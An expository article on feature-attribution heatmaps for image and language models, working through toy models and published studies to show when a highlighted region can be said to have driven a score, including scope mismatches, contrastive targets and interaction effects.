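# Region-level attribution: can an explanation of a whole input show which region drove the score?

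## How attribution maps are made and what people read from them

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model, such as the probability of a disease that it computes from an X-ray. They give each part of the input a share of the credit for that number. For an image, these shares form a heatmap. Researchers developed many of these methods for image classifiers and have since applied them to text, heart recordings and weather forecasts.

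In a typical example, *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer convolutional network to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a frontal chest X-ray. The training labels applied to whole images, without locating the disease. The researchers displayed a heatmap of the areas "most indicative of pneumonia" beside the probability. Suppose that for one patient the probability is 0.9 and the heatmap is bright over the lower left lung and dark elsewhere. Most readers will conclude that the lower left lung drove the score, meaning that something there raised the probability, which would have been lower without it. A radiologist who captioned one of the CheXNet heatmaps drew much the same conclusion, writing that the model detected disease in two lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis".

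Later work reads heatmaps in the same way. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on another chest X-ray classifier, says in its heatmap caption that red means "greater influence on the model prediction". The survey in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* described heatmaps to clinicians as showing the regions that "contributed most to the model's decision". Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the practical hope that physicians could notice when a model relies on an irrelevant spot. These are all causal claims about regions, but the software computed one number per pixel or grid cell. Whether those numbers support a claim about a region depends on how the method produced them.

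### Scores, regions and baselines

The input $x$ has positions $x_1, \dots, x_d$, which may be pixels, patches, tokens or time steps. The *output score* $f(x)$ is the single number being explained. For CheXNet it could be the pneumonia probability or the logit, the unbounded number that the network converts into a probability. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that most methods require one differentiable number, so an analyst whose model has many outputs must pick one or combine several into a sum or mean.

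An *input region* $R$ is a set of positions that the analyst treats as one unit, such as a lung. An *attribution map* assigns each position $i$ a number $a_i$, which is meant to be that position's contribution to $f(x)$.

A contribution is measured against a *baseline* $x'$, the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for "information absent", such as a black image, a blurred copy, the average of the dataset, or a sample of training images. Some methods make the user choose a baseline. Others have one built in, usually zero, and its meaning depends on how the data were scaled. CheXNet's inputs were normalised with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so a zero there means an average shade of grey, not black. Higgs and colleagues give a more extreme case from the Lorenz system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos.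 In its raw coordinates, the all-zero state lies outside the set of states the system settles into, so a method with a zero baseline explains departures from a condition that never occurs.

Some methods also have the property of *completeness*: the attributions add up to the output score minus the baseline score,

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

### The main families of methods

A toy model with four patches makes the formulas easier to compare. Let $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ each equal 1 when the patch is visible and 0 when the baseline replaces it, and let

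$$f = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.2B + 0.2AB + 0.1C.$$

The full image scores 0.9 and the blank one 0.1. Patches $A$ and $B$ together cover the lower left lung and reinforce each other through the product term. Patch $D$, a corner of the film, has no effect.

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when position $i$ changes slightly and everything else stays put. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes gradient maps as highlighting regions that "if changed, would most influence the output", and warns that they are local: after a change to a single pixel, the map may look very different. A gradient is a slope and involves no baseline, so it is not yet a contribution. Input times gradient turns it into one,

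$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

by multiplying the slope by the distance from zero. In a linear model this is exactly what each input adds to the output. In any other model it is a first-order approximation to $f(x) - f(0)$, and a position whose value is near zero gets almost no credit however steep the slope.

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

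$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The method integrates gradients along a path because the network's score can saturate. Once an image contains ample evidence for pneumonia, small changes may barely move the score, and the gradient at $x$ is then close to zero even for pixels that strongly affected the score earlier on the path. Completeness holds automatically, because integrating the score's gradient along a path gives the difference between the scores at its two ends.

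Class activation maps, the method behind the CheXNet heatmaps, are built from the output of the network's last convolutional layer. This output is a coarse grid with many channels, each responding to a learned pattern. The method multiplies each channel by the weight the final layer gives it for the chosen class, adds the results cell by cell, and stretches the resulting grid over the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), a 320-pixel X-ray becomes a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. If a network averages the grid before a linear final layer, the cells sum to the logit minus its bias, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM, a widely used generalisation, takes its channel weights from gradients and keeps only the positive part of the sum. Both methods assign credit to grid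 cells, which does not by itself show which pixels supplied the evidence.

Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. It replaces a region with the baseline, runs the model again and records the fall in the score, the *deletion effect*:

$$a_R = f(x) - f(x_{R \leftarrow x'}).$$

Sliding a window over the image and repeating the measurement yields a map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, compared this procedure, with a window of 64 by 64 pixels and a step of 8, against their own method of random masking. RISE draws thousands of random masks $M$, multiplies the image by each and averages the scores of the masked images in which position $i$ stayed visible:

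$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\,\big|\,M_i = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(i).$$

Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarged them smoothly and shifted them at random to avoid the odd effects of switching single pixels on and off. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) explains that, ignoring the smoothing, a pixel's value is the mean prediction when that pixel is present. This makes the absolute value hard to interpret. In the toy model, where every patch is visible half the time, the useless patch $D$ gets 0.45, which is the average score over all masks.

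Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $f(S)$ the score when the features in $S$ keep their real values and the baseline fills in the rest. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

which is the average amount that feature $i$ adds to the score over all orders in which the features could arrive. Shapley values satisfy completeness. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so exact computation is hopeless for the pixels of an image, and the practical tools under the name SHAP approximate the sum.

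Applied to the toy model, with the patches as features and a blank image as the baseline, the methods give these numbers:

| Patch | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | RISE | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.80 |

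The score rises by 0.8 from the blank input to the full one, and only the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values sum to that increase. Occlusion counts the whole joint term $0.2AB$ twice, once for $A$ and once for $B$, because removing either patch eliminates it. Some pairs of columns are identical because the formula is so simple. In a real network, all five would usually differ.

### From a map to a number for a region

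A claim about the lower left lung needs one number for that region, and there are two ways to get it. One is to compute the map first and then sum the credit inside the region, $\sum_{i \in R} a_i$. Chapagai and colleagues used a version of this. They divided the share of positive attribution that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a uniform map scores 1. Such shares show where the credit lies but not its total amount, and this one also leaves out negative credit.

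The other way is to define the region as a single feature before computing anything. Occlusion does this when the occluded window is the region. LIME does it with superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. It switches whole superpixels on and off to make many altered copies of the image, then fits a simple linear model to the copies' scores.

The two routes can give different results. Removing $A$ and $B$ together from the toy image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, a deletion effect of 0.7. Summing their separate occlusion credits gives 0.9, which is more than the score's rise from the blank image to the full one.

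### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

People judge heatmaps by several standards that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how well a heatmap matches what the model's output depends on under a stated intervention, such as greying out pixels. *Plausibility* is how well it matches what a person expects to see highlighted. *Localisation* is how well it matches an annotated object or lesion.

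Plausibility is the easiest to measure. Clinicians rated 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, all from correctly classified images, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye tracking to compare heatmaps with where five radiologists looked. On one metric, the heatmaps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. Neither method changes the X-ray and reruns the model, so neither can show what the output depends on.

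The usual test of localisation is the *pointing game*. A map scores a hit when its highest point falls inside the annotated region, and the hit rate is the fraction of maps that score a hit. A stricter test thresholds the map and computes its intersection over union with the annotation, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A map can pass the first test with very little overlap. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) show a map for fluid around the lung that counts as a hit even though its intersection over union with the radiologists' outline is only 0.078. Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for their convolutional network on 520 findings from Stanford X-rays, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

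When a map misses the lesion, either the attribution method put the credit in the wrong place or the network relied on something outside the lesion. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know which happened. In the second case, the map is faithful but still gets a low localisation score. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier outputs "car" because of the road, a correct explanation highlights the road and fails the pointing game.

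Correct predictions do not reliably come with plausible maps either. Chapagai and colleagues measured plausibility by how concentrated the credit was in the chest, and tested whether this separates true findings from false alarms. When they paired true findings with false alarms from the hospital that supplied the training data, the true finding had the more concentrated map about 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The network's confidence ranked the pairs correctly 65% of the time. Concentration did better on X-rays from Vietnam, at 62%, but still worse than confidence. They attribute this to confident false alarms also coming from strong evidence, which is in the chest just as it is for true findings. A map of such an error can therefore be both plausible and faithful.

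### Deletion and insertion curves

Testing faithfulness requires changing the input. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two procedures still in common use. For the *deletion curve*, one removes pixels in batches, in order of decreasing attribution, runs the model after each batch and plots the score against the fraction removed. A good map ranks the important pixels first, so the score drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the *insertion curve*, one starts from a baseline image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

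Suppose a map ranks the toy patches in the order $A, B, C, D$. Deleting them one by one in that order changes the score from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With straight lines between these points, the area under the deletion curve is 0.30. Inserting the patches into a blank image in the same order changes the score from 0.1 to 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.65. A map with the ranking reversed would score 0.65 on deletion and 0.30 on insertion, which is worse on both.

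The two curves often use different baselines. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred hole from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because sharp-edged pieces on a plain canvas can create false evidence; for example, an oval piece may look like a balloon. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Such comparisons need some care, because *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion tends to favour sharp maps and insertion spread-out ones. Researchers working on text run similar tests called comprehensiveness (remove the important words) and sufficiency (keep only those). Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with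 Controlled Retained Information*, note that cutting words out entirely can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

A more basic limit for claims about regions is that both curves depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. All five methods in the table rank the patches in the order $A, B, C, D$, so they all get the same 0.30 and 0.65. But the total credit for the lower left lung is 0.7 with Shapley values, 0.9 with occlusion and 1.25 with RISE.

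## Which score was explained, and which score the claim is about

In the toy image, the lung's credit of 0.7 or 0.9 went towards a single score, $f$. Real models often produce many scores. A segmentation network has one for every class at every pixel, and a language model has one for every word it could write next. The heatmap alone doesn't show which of these scores the analyst chose to explain.

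The *target* of an explanation consists of the output score, the alternative it is compared with (if any) and the baseline. Claims also have targets. For example, "This patch made the network choose husky over shih-tzu" is about the difference between two class scores, even if the heatmap beside it explains only the husky score. A *scope mismatch* occurs when someone uses an explanation of one output score to support a claim about another.

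Adding a constant to a score changes no gradient and no deletion effect. Multiplying it by a positive constant rescales the map without reordering it, so the sum and the mean of a fixed set of outputs give the same ranking. Scores that differ in other ways can have completely different maps for the same input, even if they come from the same model.

### Two outputs and their sum

Take a model with two input positions, $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, and two outputs:

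$$L = 2a + b, \qquad R = 4b - a.$$

Let $a = b = 1$ and let the baseline be 0. Both outputs then equal 3. The model is linear, so input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all agree on the credit:

| Score explained | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left output, $L$ | 2 | 1 |
| Right output, $R$ | −1 | 4 |
| Sum, $L + R$ | 1 | 5 |
| Difference, $L - R$ | 3 | −3 |

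In the map for the sum, $b$ gets five times as much credit as $a$, but for the left output alone, $a$ gets twice as much as $b$. An analyst who explains the sum and concludes that $b$ was the main driver of the left output is therefore wrong. The map for the sum is faithful, since deleting $b$ lowers the sum from 6 to 1, but four points of that drop come from the right output.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking. If "information absent" means $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, perhaps because $a$ is nearly always 1 in the data, then $a$ gets a credit of 0 for the left output and $b$ gets 1.

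The separate maps cannot be recovered from the summed one. Suppose a second model swaps the two formulas, so that its left output is $4b - a$ and its right output is $2a + b$. Its outputs are also 3 and 3, and its summed map is also 1 and 5. A reader with only these numbers cannot tell which model produced them, although $a$ raises the left output in one and lowers it in the other. In general, with $n$ outputs and $d$ input positions, the summed map and the output values leave $(n-1)(d-1)$ of the individual credits undetermined, which is 9,801 for 100 outputs and 100 positions. Cropping the summed map to the left half does not help, because the credit of 1 for $a$ in the first model still combines $+2$ for the left output with $-1$ for the right.

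For all the methods in the table, adding the separate maps gives the map for the summed score, because their credits add up when scores do. This fails for methods that discard negative credit, as Grad-CAM does in its last step. With negative credit set to zero, the left map is (2, 1) and the right map is (0, 4). These add up to (2, 5), but the clipped map for the summed score is (1, 5).

### Choosing the words to explain

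Generated text raises the same problem, because a caption is a series of outputs. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, present a method called EAGLE that makes the user name the target. It applies to multimodal language models, which take an image and a prompt and write an answer one token at a time. The user selects any set of tokens in the answer, from a single word to the whole sentence. EAGLE cuts the image into superpixels and scores a set of them, $S$, by

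$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, p_i(S) + 1 - p_i(V \setminus S) \Big],$$

where $V$ is the full set of superpixels and $p_i(S)$ is the probability of the $i$-th selected token when the model sees only the superpixels in $S$. The first term is large if $S$ is enough to produce the words, and the rest is large if the words become unlikely without $S$. EAGLE builds its map greedily, adding at each step the superpixel that raises $F$ the most.

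The choice of tokens greatly affects the deletion score. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Chen and colleagues report an area under the deletion curve of 0.46 for the whole caption, 0.30 for only the tokens strongly affected by masking the entire image, and 0.21 in a separate test on the words for objects. Many words in a caption are predictable from the words before them and stay likely without the image, so they keep the curve high whichever pixels are removed. A map for the whole caption is therefore a poor guide to what produced a particular word, such as "boat".

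EAGLE beat the competing methods on all these tests, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because EAGLE's search maximises almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion curves measure.

EAGLE holds the earlier words fixed when it computes each word's probability, so a map for the single word "boat" in "a man in a boat" explains why "boat" followed "a man in a", but not why the model wrote those earlier words. It might have written different ones with part of the image missing.

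### One class, or a choice between two

With classifiers, a different mismatch arises when people take the map for the winning class to show why that class won. In the two-output model, $L$ and $R$ can be treated as the logits of two classes, left and right. The map for $L$ gives $b$ a positive credit of 1, and deleting $b$ does lower $L$ from 3 to 2. But it also lowers $R$ from 3 to −1, so the left class goes from a tie to a probability of about 0.95. Position $b$ raises the left logit but raises the right logit more, so it counts against choosing the left class. Only the map for $L - R$, in the last row of the table, shows this.

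Multi-class classifiers usually turn logits $y_1, \dots, y_c$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_t = e^{y_t} / \sum_s e^{y_s}$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes no probability, since the extra factor cancels, but adds the gradient of $g$ to every logit's gradient map. Adding $10b$ to both logits above, for instance, raises the left class's credit for $b$ from 1 to 11 without changing the classifier's predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image with a soccer ball. Altering the network radically changes the Grad-CAM heatmap for the logit, while the heatmap for the probability stays the same.

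This proves that a logit map can be arbitrary, but not that logit maps usually are. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible. They suggest that training happens to make the logits track how typical an image is of its class, and in their experiments, strengthening that relationship improved the maps. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what makes the picture a typical husky, which is not why the network scored husky above another breed.

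Maps for rival classes can be nearly identical. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows an image of a zebra and an elephant in which layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, highlights both animals whichever class it explains. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (2023), Xie, Li and colleagues describe a screwdriver to which a network assigned 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost the same, but when the researchers contrasted the classes, the handle stood out for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

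*Contrastive* explanations set the target to a comparison from the start. The simplest target is the logit difference $y_t - y_s$, which equals $\log(p_t/p_s)$ and is immune to adding $g$. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare the class with all its rivals at once, weighting each by how likely the network considers it. They show that for gradients this amounts to explaining the probability:

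$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla y_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

A softmax probability compares one class with the others. A logit is a comparison only when the network has a single yes-or-no output, like CheXNet's for pneumonia, where the logit measures "yes" against "no".

Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross, which their network classified as a northern fulmar (probability 0.731, against 0.221 for albatross). Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both species. Blurring the pixels with negative credit for "albatross" should have raised the albatross probability or left it about the same, but the probability fell to 0.013. With the contrastive map, the same procedure raised it to 0.835. This is one image, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) note in *Reproducibility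 review of "Why Not Other Classes"* that all the results, including those from the wider tests, use class probability as the measure, so a method that explains the probability was bound to beat one that explains the logit. The results are best taken as evidence that an explanation has to target the score the question is about.

Many published maps leave unclear whether they explain logits or probabilities. According to Wang and Wang, Integrated Gradients was meant for probabilities but often explains logits, because PyTorch models usually omit the softmax step. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also finds that current methods do not clearly distinguish the two. In its tests, class activation methods did better when they explained probabilities, and integration-based methods did better when they explained logits. Explaining logits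 also improved localisation for gradient-based and integration-based methods. Better localisation does not justify using logits for a claim about the choice between classes, since the evidence for both classes may lie on the same object.

The gap between the two scores is wider in language models, because each word competes with tens of thousands of others. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". A standard map for "barking" mostly credits the last word, "from", which is needed to predict a verb ending in "-ing". The credit moves to "dog" when the map explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and to "stop" when it explains "barking" rather than "walking".

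A map that explains the right score can still be hard for people to use. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured, for 4,000 judgements in total. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary input-times-gradient maps and 65.6% with contrastive ones. When the model's own choice was wrong, they were right only 52% of the time even with contrastive maps, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

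### Broad and narrow categories

People may also use a heatmap for "husky" to support a claim about "dog", or the reverse. Suppose a network gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for shih-tzu and 0.1 for cat. Covering the markings on the face changes these to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The markings have a deletion effect of 0.3 on "husky" and none on "dog", whose probability stays at 0.9. If covering the muzzle instead shifted probability from both breeds to cat, the muzzle would matter for "dog".

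Xie and colleagues treat a group of classes $C$ as one compound class with probability $\sum_{c \in C} p_c$ and logit $\log \sum_{c \in C} e^{y_c}$. In a picture of several instruments, a network's top five classes were cello, violin, banjo and two kinds of guitar. Contrasting the compound class of cello and violin with the other three classes highlighted the right-hand side of the image, where the disputed instrument was. Contrasting cello with violin highlighted the bottom of that instrument's body, the feature that decided which of the two names it got.

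Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, combine these distinctions in a taxonomy they call Reference-Frame × Granularity. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity runs from a single class to a group ("Why dog?"). They argue that standard tests such as deletion cover only the pointwise, single-class case, and they propose four metrics for the rest. Each one is the area under a deletion curve that covers 10% to 90% of the image, with black as the baseline and a different combination of softmax probabilities as the score:

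| Metric | Example question | Quantity tracked as pixels go black |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why this class and not that one? | Lead of class A over class B, after removing evidence for B over A |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | Half of: fall for sports car plus mean rise for the other cars |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | Mean fall over all cars |
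| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Half of: mean fall over cars plus mean rise over trucks |

They produced the maps by running existing methods on the matching target, such as $f_A - f_B$ for two classes or $\sum_{c \in G} f_c$ for a group $G$. The group sum can mislead if the scores are logits, as they are in the paper's contrastive version of Grad-CAM. For example, evidence that rules out one unlikely breed lowers the sum of the dog logits without making the image any less likely to show a dog. The compound logit of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem.

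Elisha and colleagues compared five methods on each of four networks, using three image collections. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends path integration to the network's inner layers, came first on all four metrics. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its scores (with Grad-CAM's in parentheses) were 25.1 (22.6) on CCS, 5.4 (4.5) on CGC, 46.2 (42.6) on PGS and 36.4 (32.5) on CGS. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop the method. It came only third on an older contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric is flawed, though it could equally be evidence against the method.

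They also conclude from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas do not support that comparison. Every group has at least five classes, and probabilities add up to at most 1, so the mean fall in probability over a group cannot exceed 0.2. The published 46.2 must be on some other scale, so a difference between columns may reflect only the scaling. Comparing methods within a column is safer.

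The taxonomy is mainly useful for stating the question before computing anything. The experiments do not show how much harm it does to use a map made for one question to answer another, because they score each map only on its own question. A direct test would score an ordinary "Why sports car?" map on "Why sports car and not convertible?" and compare the result with the contrastive map's score.

### Averages over many inputs

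Researchers often average maps over a dataset to describe a model's general behaviour. The average map explains the mean score over those inputs, and it may not resemble the map for any single input. For example, if 100 X-rays each show a shadow in one lung, half on the left and half on the right, and each map gives 0.8 to the lung with the shadow and zero to the other, the mean map gives 0.4 to each lung. No patient's map has that pattern. If a region raises the score in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its mean credit is zero, even though it changes the score in every image.

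The individual maps cannot be recovered from the mean, for the same reason as with summed outputs. Yin and Neubig avoided this problem when they studied GPT-2's general habits. For each target word, they took 500 sentences, computed a contrastive map for every sentence and alternative word, and joined each alternative's maps end to end instead of averaging them. They then grouped alternatives with similar joined maps. When the target was "he", one group consisted of feminine pronouns, which suggests that the model uses similar context to rule them all out. This finding is about the model's vocabulary, so a claim about one sentence still needs that sentence's own map.

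### The place of an output and the place of its evidence

When the output is an image, explaining a region's own score does not guarantee that the credit will fall inside that region. A segmentation network labels certain pixels "boat", and those pixels form the output region. But the network may base that label on the water around the hull, just as a classifier may recognise a car by the road. An analyst can therefore explain the boat's own score, as methods for segmentation and detection do, and still find a map that is bright over the water. Such *off-target credit* can be faithful, as in the two-output model, where a third of the left output's credit belongs to $b$, on the right.

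In one of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined, the region that decided the model's answer was on a different object from the one the question was about. They asked InternVL3.5, a multimodal model, whether an image contained a spoon. It answered "No", although a spoon lay partly hidden under a fork. They set the target to the correct answer, "Yes", and used EAGLE to trace the mistake to the head of the fork. When they removed that part of the image, the model reported the spoon.

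Across four models, removing at most a tenth of the superpixels corrected 74% to 80% of such wrong answers, compared with 35% to 42% for the best competing method on each model. The procedure requires someone to know the right answer beforehand. Also, when a question has only two possible answers, a search for regions favouring the other answer can flip the model's choice fairly easily, so a corrected answer does not by itself prove that the removed region misled the model in the way the picture suggests.

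## What it means for a region to drive a score

Even when a map explains the right score, "this region drove it" can mean several things. To test such a causal claim, an analyst changes the region, holds every other position fixed and reads the new score. The result depends on the rest of the input, so testing the same region in a full image and in an otherwise blank one can give opposite results.

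### Deletion, insertion and joint effects

With regions as the features in the Shapley formula, the deletion effect of a region $R$ has a counterpart, the *insertion effect*, which measures what $R$ adds to an otherwise blank input:

$$\text{deletion effect} = f(N) - f(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{insertion effect} = f(R) - f(\varnothing).$$

In the toy X-ray, patch $A$ has a deletion effect of 0.5 but an insertion effect of 0.3, because the term $0.2AB$ contributes only when both patches are visible. Both effects also depend on what replaces the missing patches.

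A region is *necessary* for a score if the score disappears without it, and *sufficient* if the region preserves the score on its own. Scores are numbers, so both definitions need a tolerance. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set $R$ as sufficient within $\epsilon$ if $|f(N) - f(R)| \le \epsilon$, and as necessary within $\epsilon$ if $|f(N \setminus R) - f(\varnothing)| \le \epsilon$. This definition of necessity is demanding, because deleting the set must bring the score close to the baseline. Patches $A$ and $B$ together are both sufficient and necessary within 0.1. Keeping only these two gives a score of 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the whole input, and deleting them gives 0.2, compared with the baseline of 0.1. Patch $A$ alone would need a tolerance of 0.5 to count as sufficient and 0.3 to count as necessary.

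The *joint effect* of several regions is the change in the score when the analyst deletes or inserts them together. As with patches $A$ and $B$, it need not equal the sum of their separate effects. If two regions make up the whole input, the discrepancy comes from their interaction,

$$I = f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\varnothing).$$

Each region's deletion effect exceeds its insertion effect by $I$. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, so anyone who sees only that value cannot tell which effect was large.

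### Either region, both regions, or exactly one

Three small models show how much the average can leave out. Each takes an image with two regions, which are both present in the input and both removed in the baseline. The OR model outputs 1 if at least one region is present, the AND model outputs 1 only if both are, and the exclusive-or model outputs 1 if exactly one is.

| | OR | AND | Exclusive-or |
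|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both regions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score with one region | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion effect of each region | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Insertion effect of each region | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint effect of both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each region | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The OR and AND models have the same Shapley map, but their scores respond differently when one region is covered. Suppose the regions are the left and right lungs, and both have a shadow. An OR network reports pneumonia if either lung has a shadow, so covering the left one doesn't change the score. An AND network reports it only if both do, so covering the left one takes the score from 1 to 0. A doctor with only the map could not predict whether covering the left lung would change the score.

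In the exclusive-or model, the map is blank although deleting either region raises the score by 1. The full and the blank image have the same score, so by completeness the credits sum to zero, and since the two regions are interchangeable, each gets zero. Each region's insertion effect of 1 cancels its deletion effect of −1. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, point out that such cancellation can happen with Shapley values for single predictions in general, leaving a variable that influences the output with little or no credit. Sufficiency doesn't identify a region either, because the blank image already has the full image's score, which makes the empty set sufficient.

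Switching to another method only changes which models look alike. Integrated Gradients gives the same values as Shapley if the models are extended to partly visible regions with the formulas $a + b - ab$ for OR, $ab$ for AND and $a + b - 2ab$ for exclusive-or. RISE gives each region 1 in the OR model but 1/2 in the AND and exclusive-or models. Occlusion separates all three because it measures the deletion effects, but its map for the OR model is blank, as it is for a model that ignores both regions.

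The phrase "the region that drove the score" may therefore not refer to a single region. In the OR model, either of two regions was enough to produce the score, and in the AND model both were needed. Theories of causation have long dealt with such cases. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. Neither match passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it. Under the definition the paper uses, a cause is a minimal set of facts that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values. The cause of the fire is therefore the pair of matches. If the fire had needed two matches, each match would be a cause by itself.

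Applied to images, this definition makes the pair of regions the cause in the OR model and each region separately a cause in the AND model. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also follows the convention that a part of a cause is itself a cause, which makes both regions causes in both models. With or without this convention, the definition does not single out one region in either model.

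### From "highlighted" to "caused"

Someone who sees a bright region $R$ and concludes that $R$ alone drove the score relies on several premises:

1. The map explains the same score as the claim. A scope mismatch breaks this premise; the three models leave it intact.
2. A region with high credit was necessary, so the score would have been lower without it. The OR model breaks this.
3. A region with high credit was sufficient, so it would have produced the score without the others. The AND model breaks this.
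4. A region with no credit made no difference. The exclusive-or model breaks this.
5. Only one region fits the description. The OR and AND models both break this.

Not every use of a heatmap needs all five premises. A radiologist who wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same if a metal clip were hidden needs the second. An engineer who worries that the clip could trigger the diagnosis in an otherwise empty image needs the third. An auditor who wants to rule out any influence from a hospital's label in the corner needs the fourth.

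If a model adds up separate contributions from its regions, the interaction is zero. A region's deletion effect, insertion effect and Shapley value are then equal, and the second and fourth premises hold. The third holds for the region's own share of the score, and for the whole score if the region has all the credit. These premises can fail when regions interact, and large networks give them many opportunities to do so.

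If a region is chosen in advance, an analyst can measure both effects directly instead of relying on the second and third premises. This takes three more runs of the model: one without the region, one with only the region and one on the baseline. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) makes a similar case for reporting necessary and sufficient factors. It shows that a Shapley value measures how much a feature adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of other features, and argues that Shapley values only indirectly summarise the information that necessity and sufficiency give directly.

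### Redundancy and context in real classifiers

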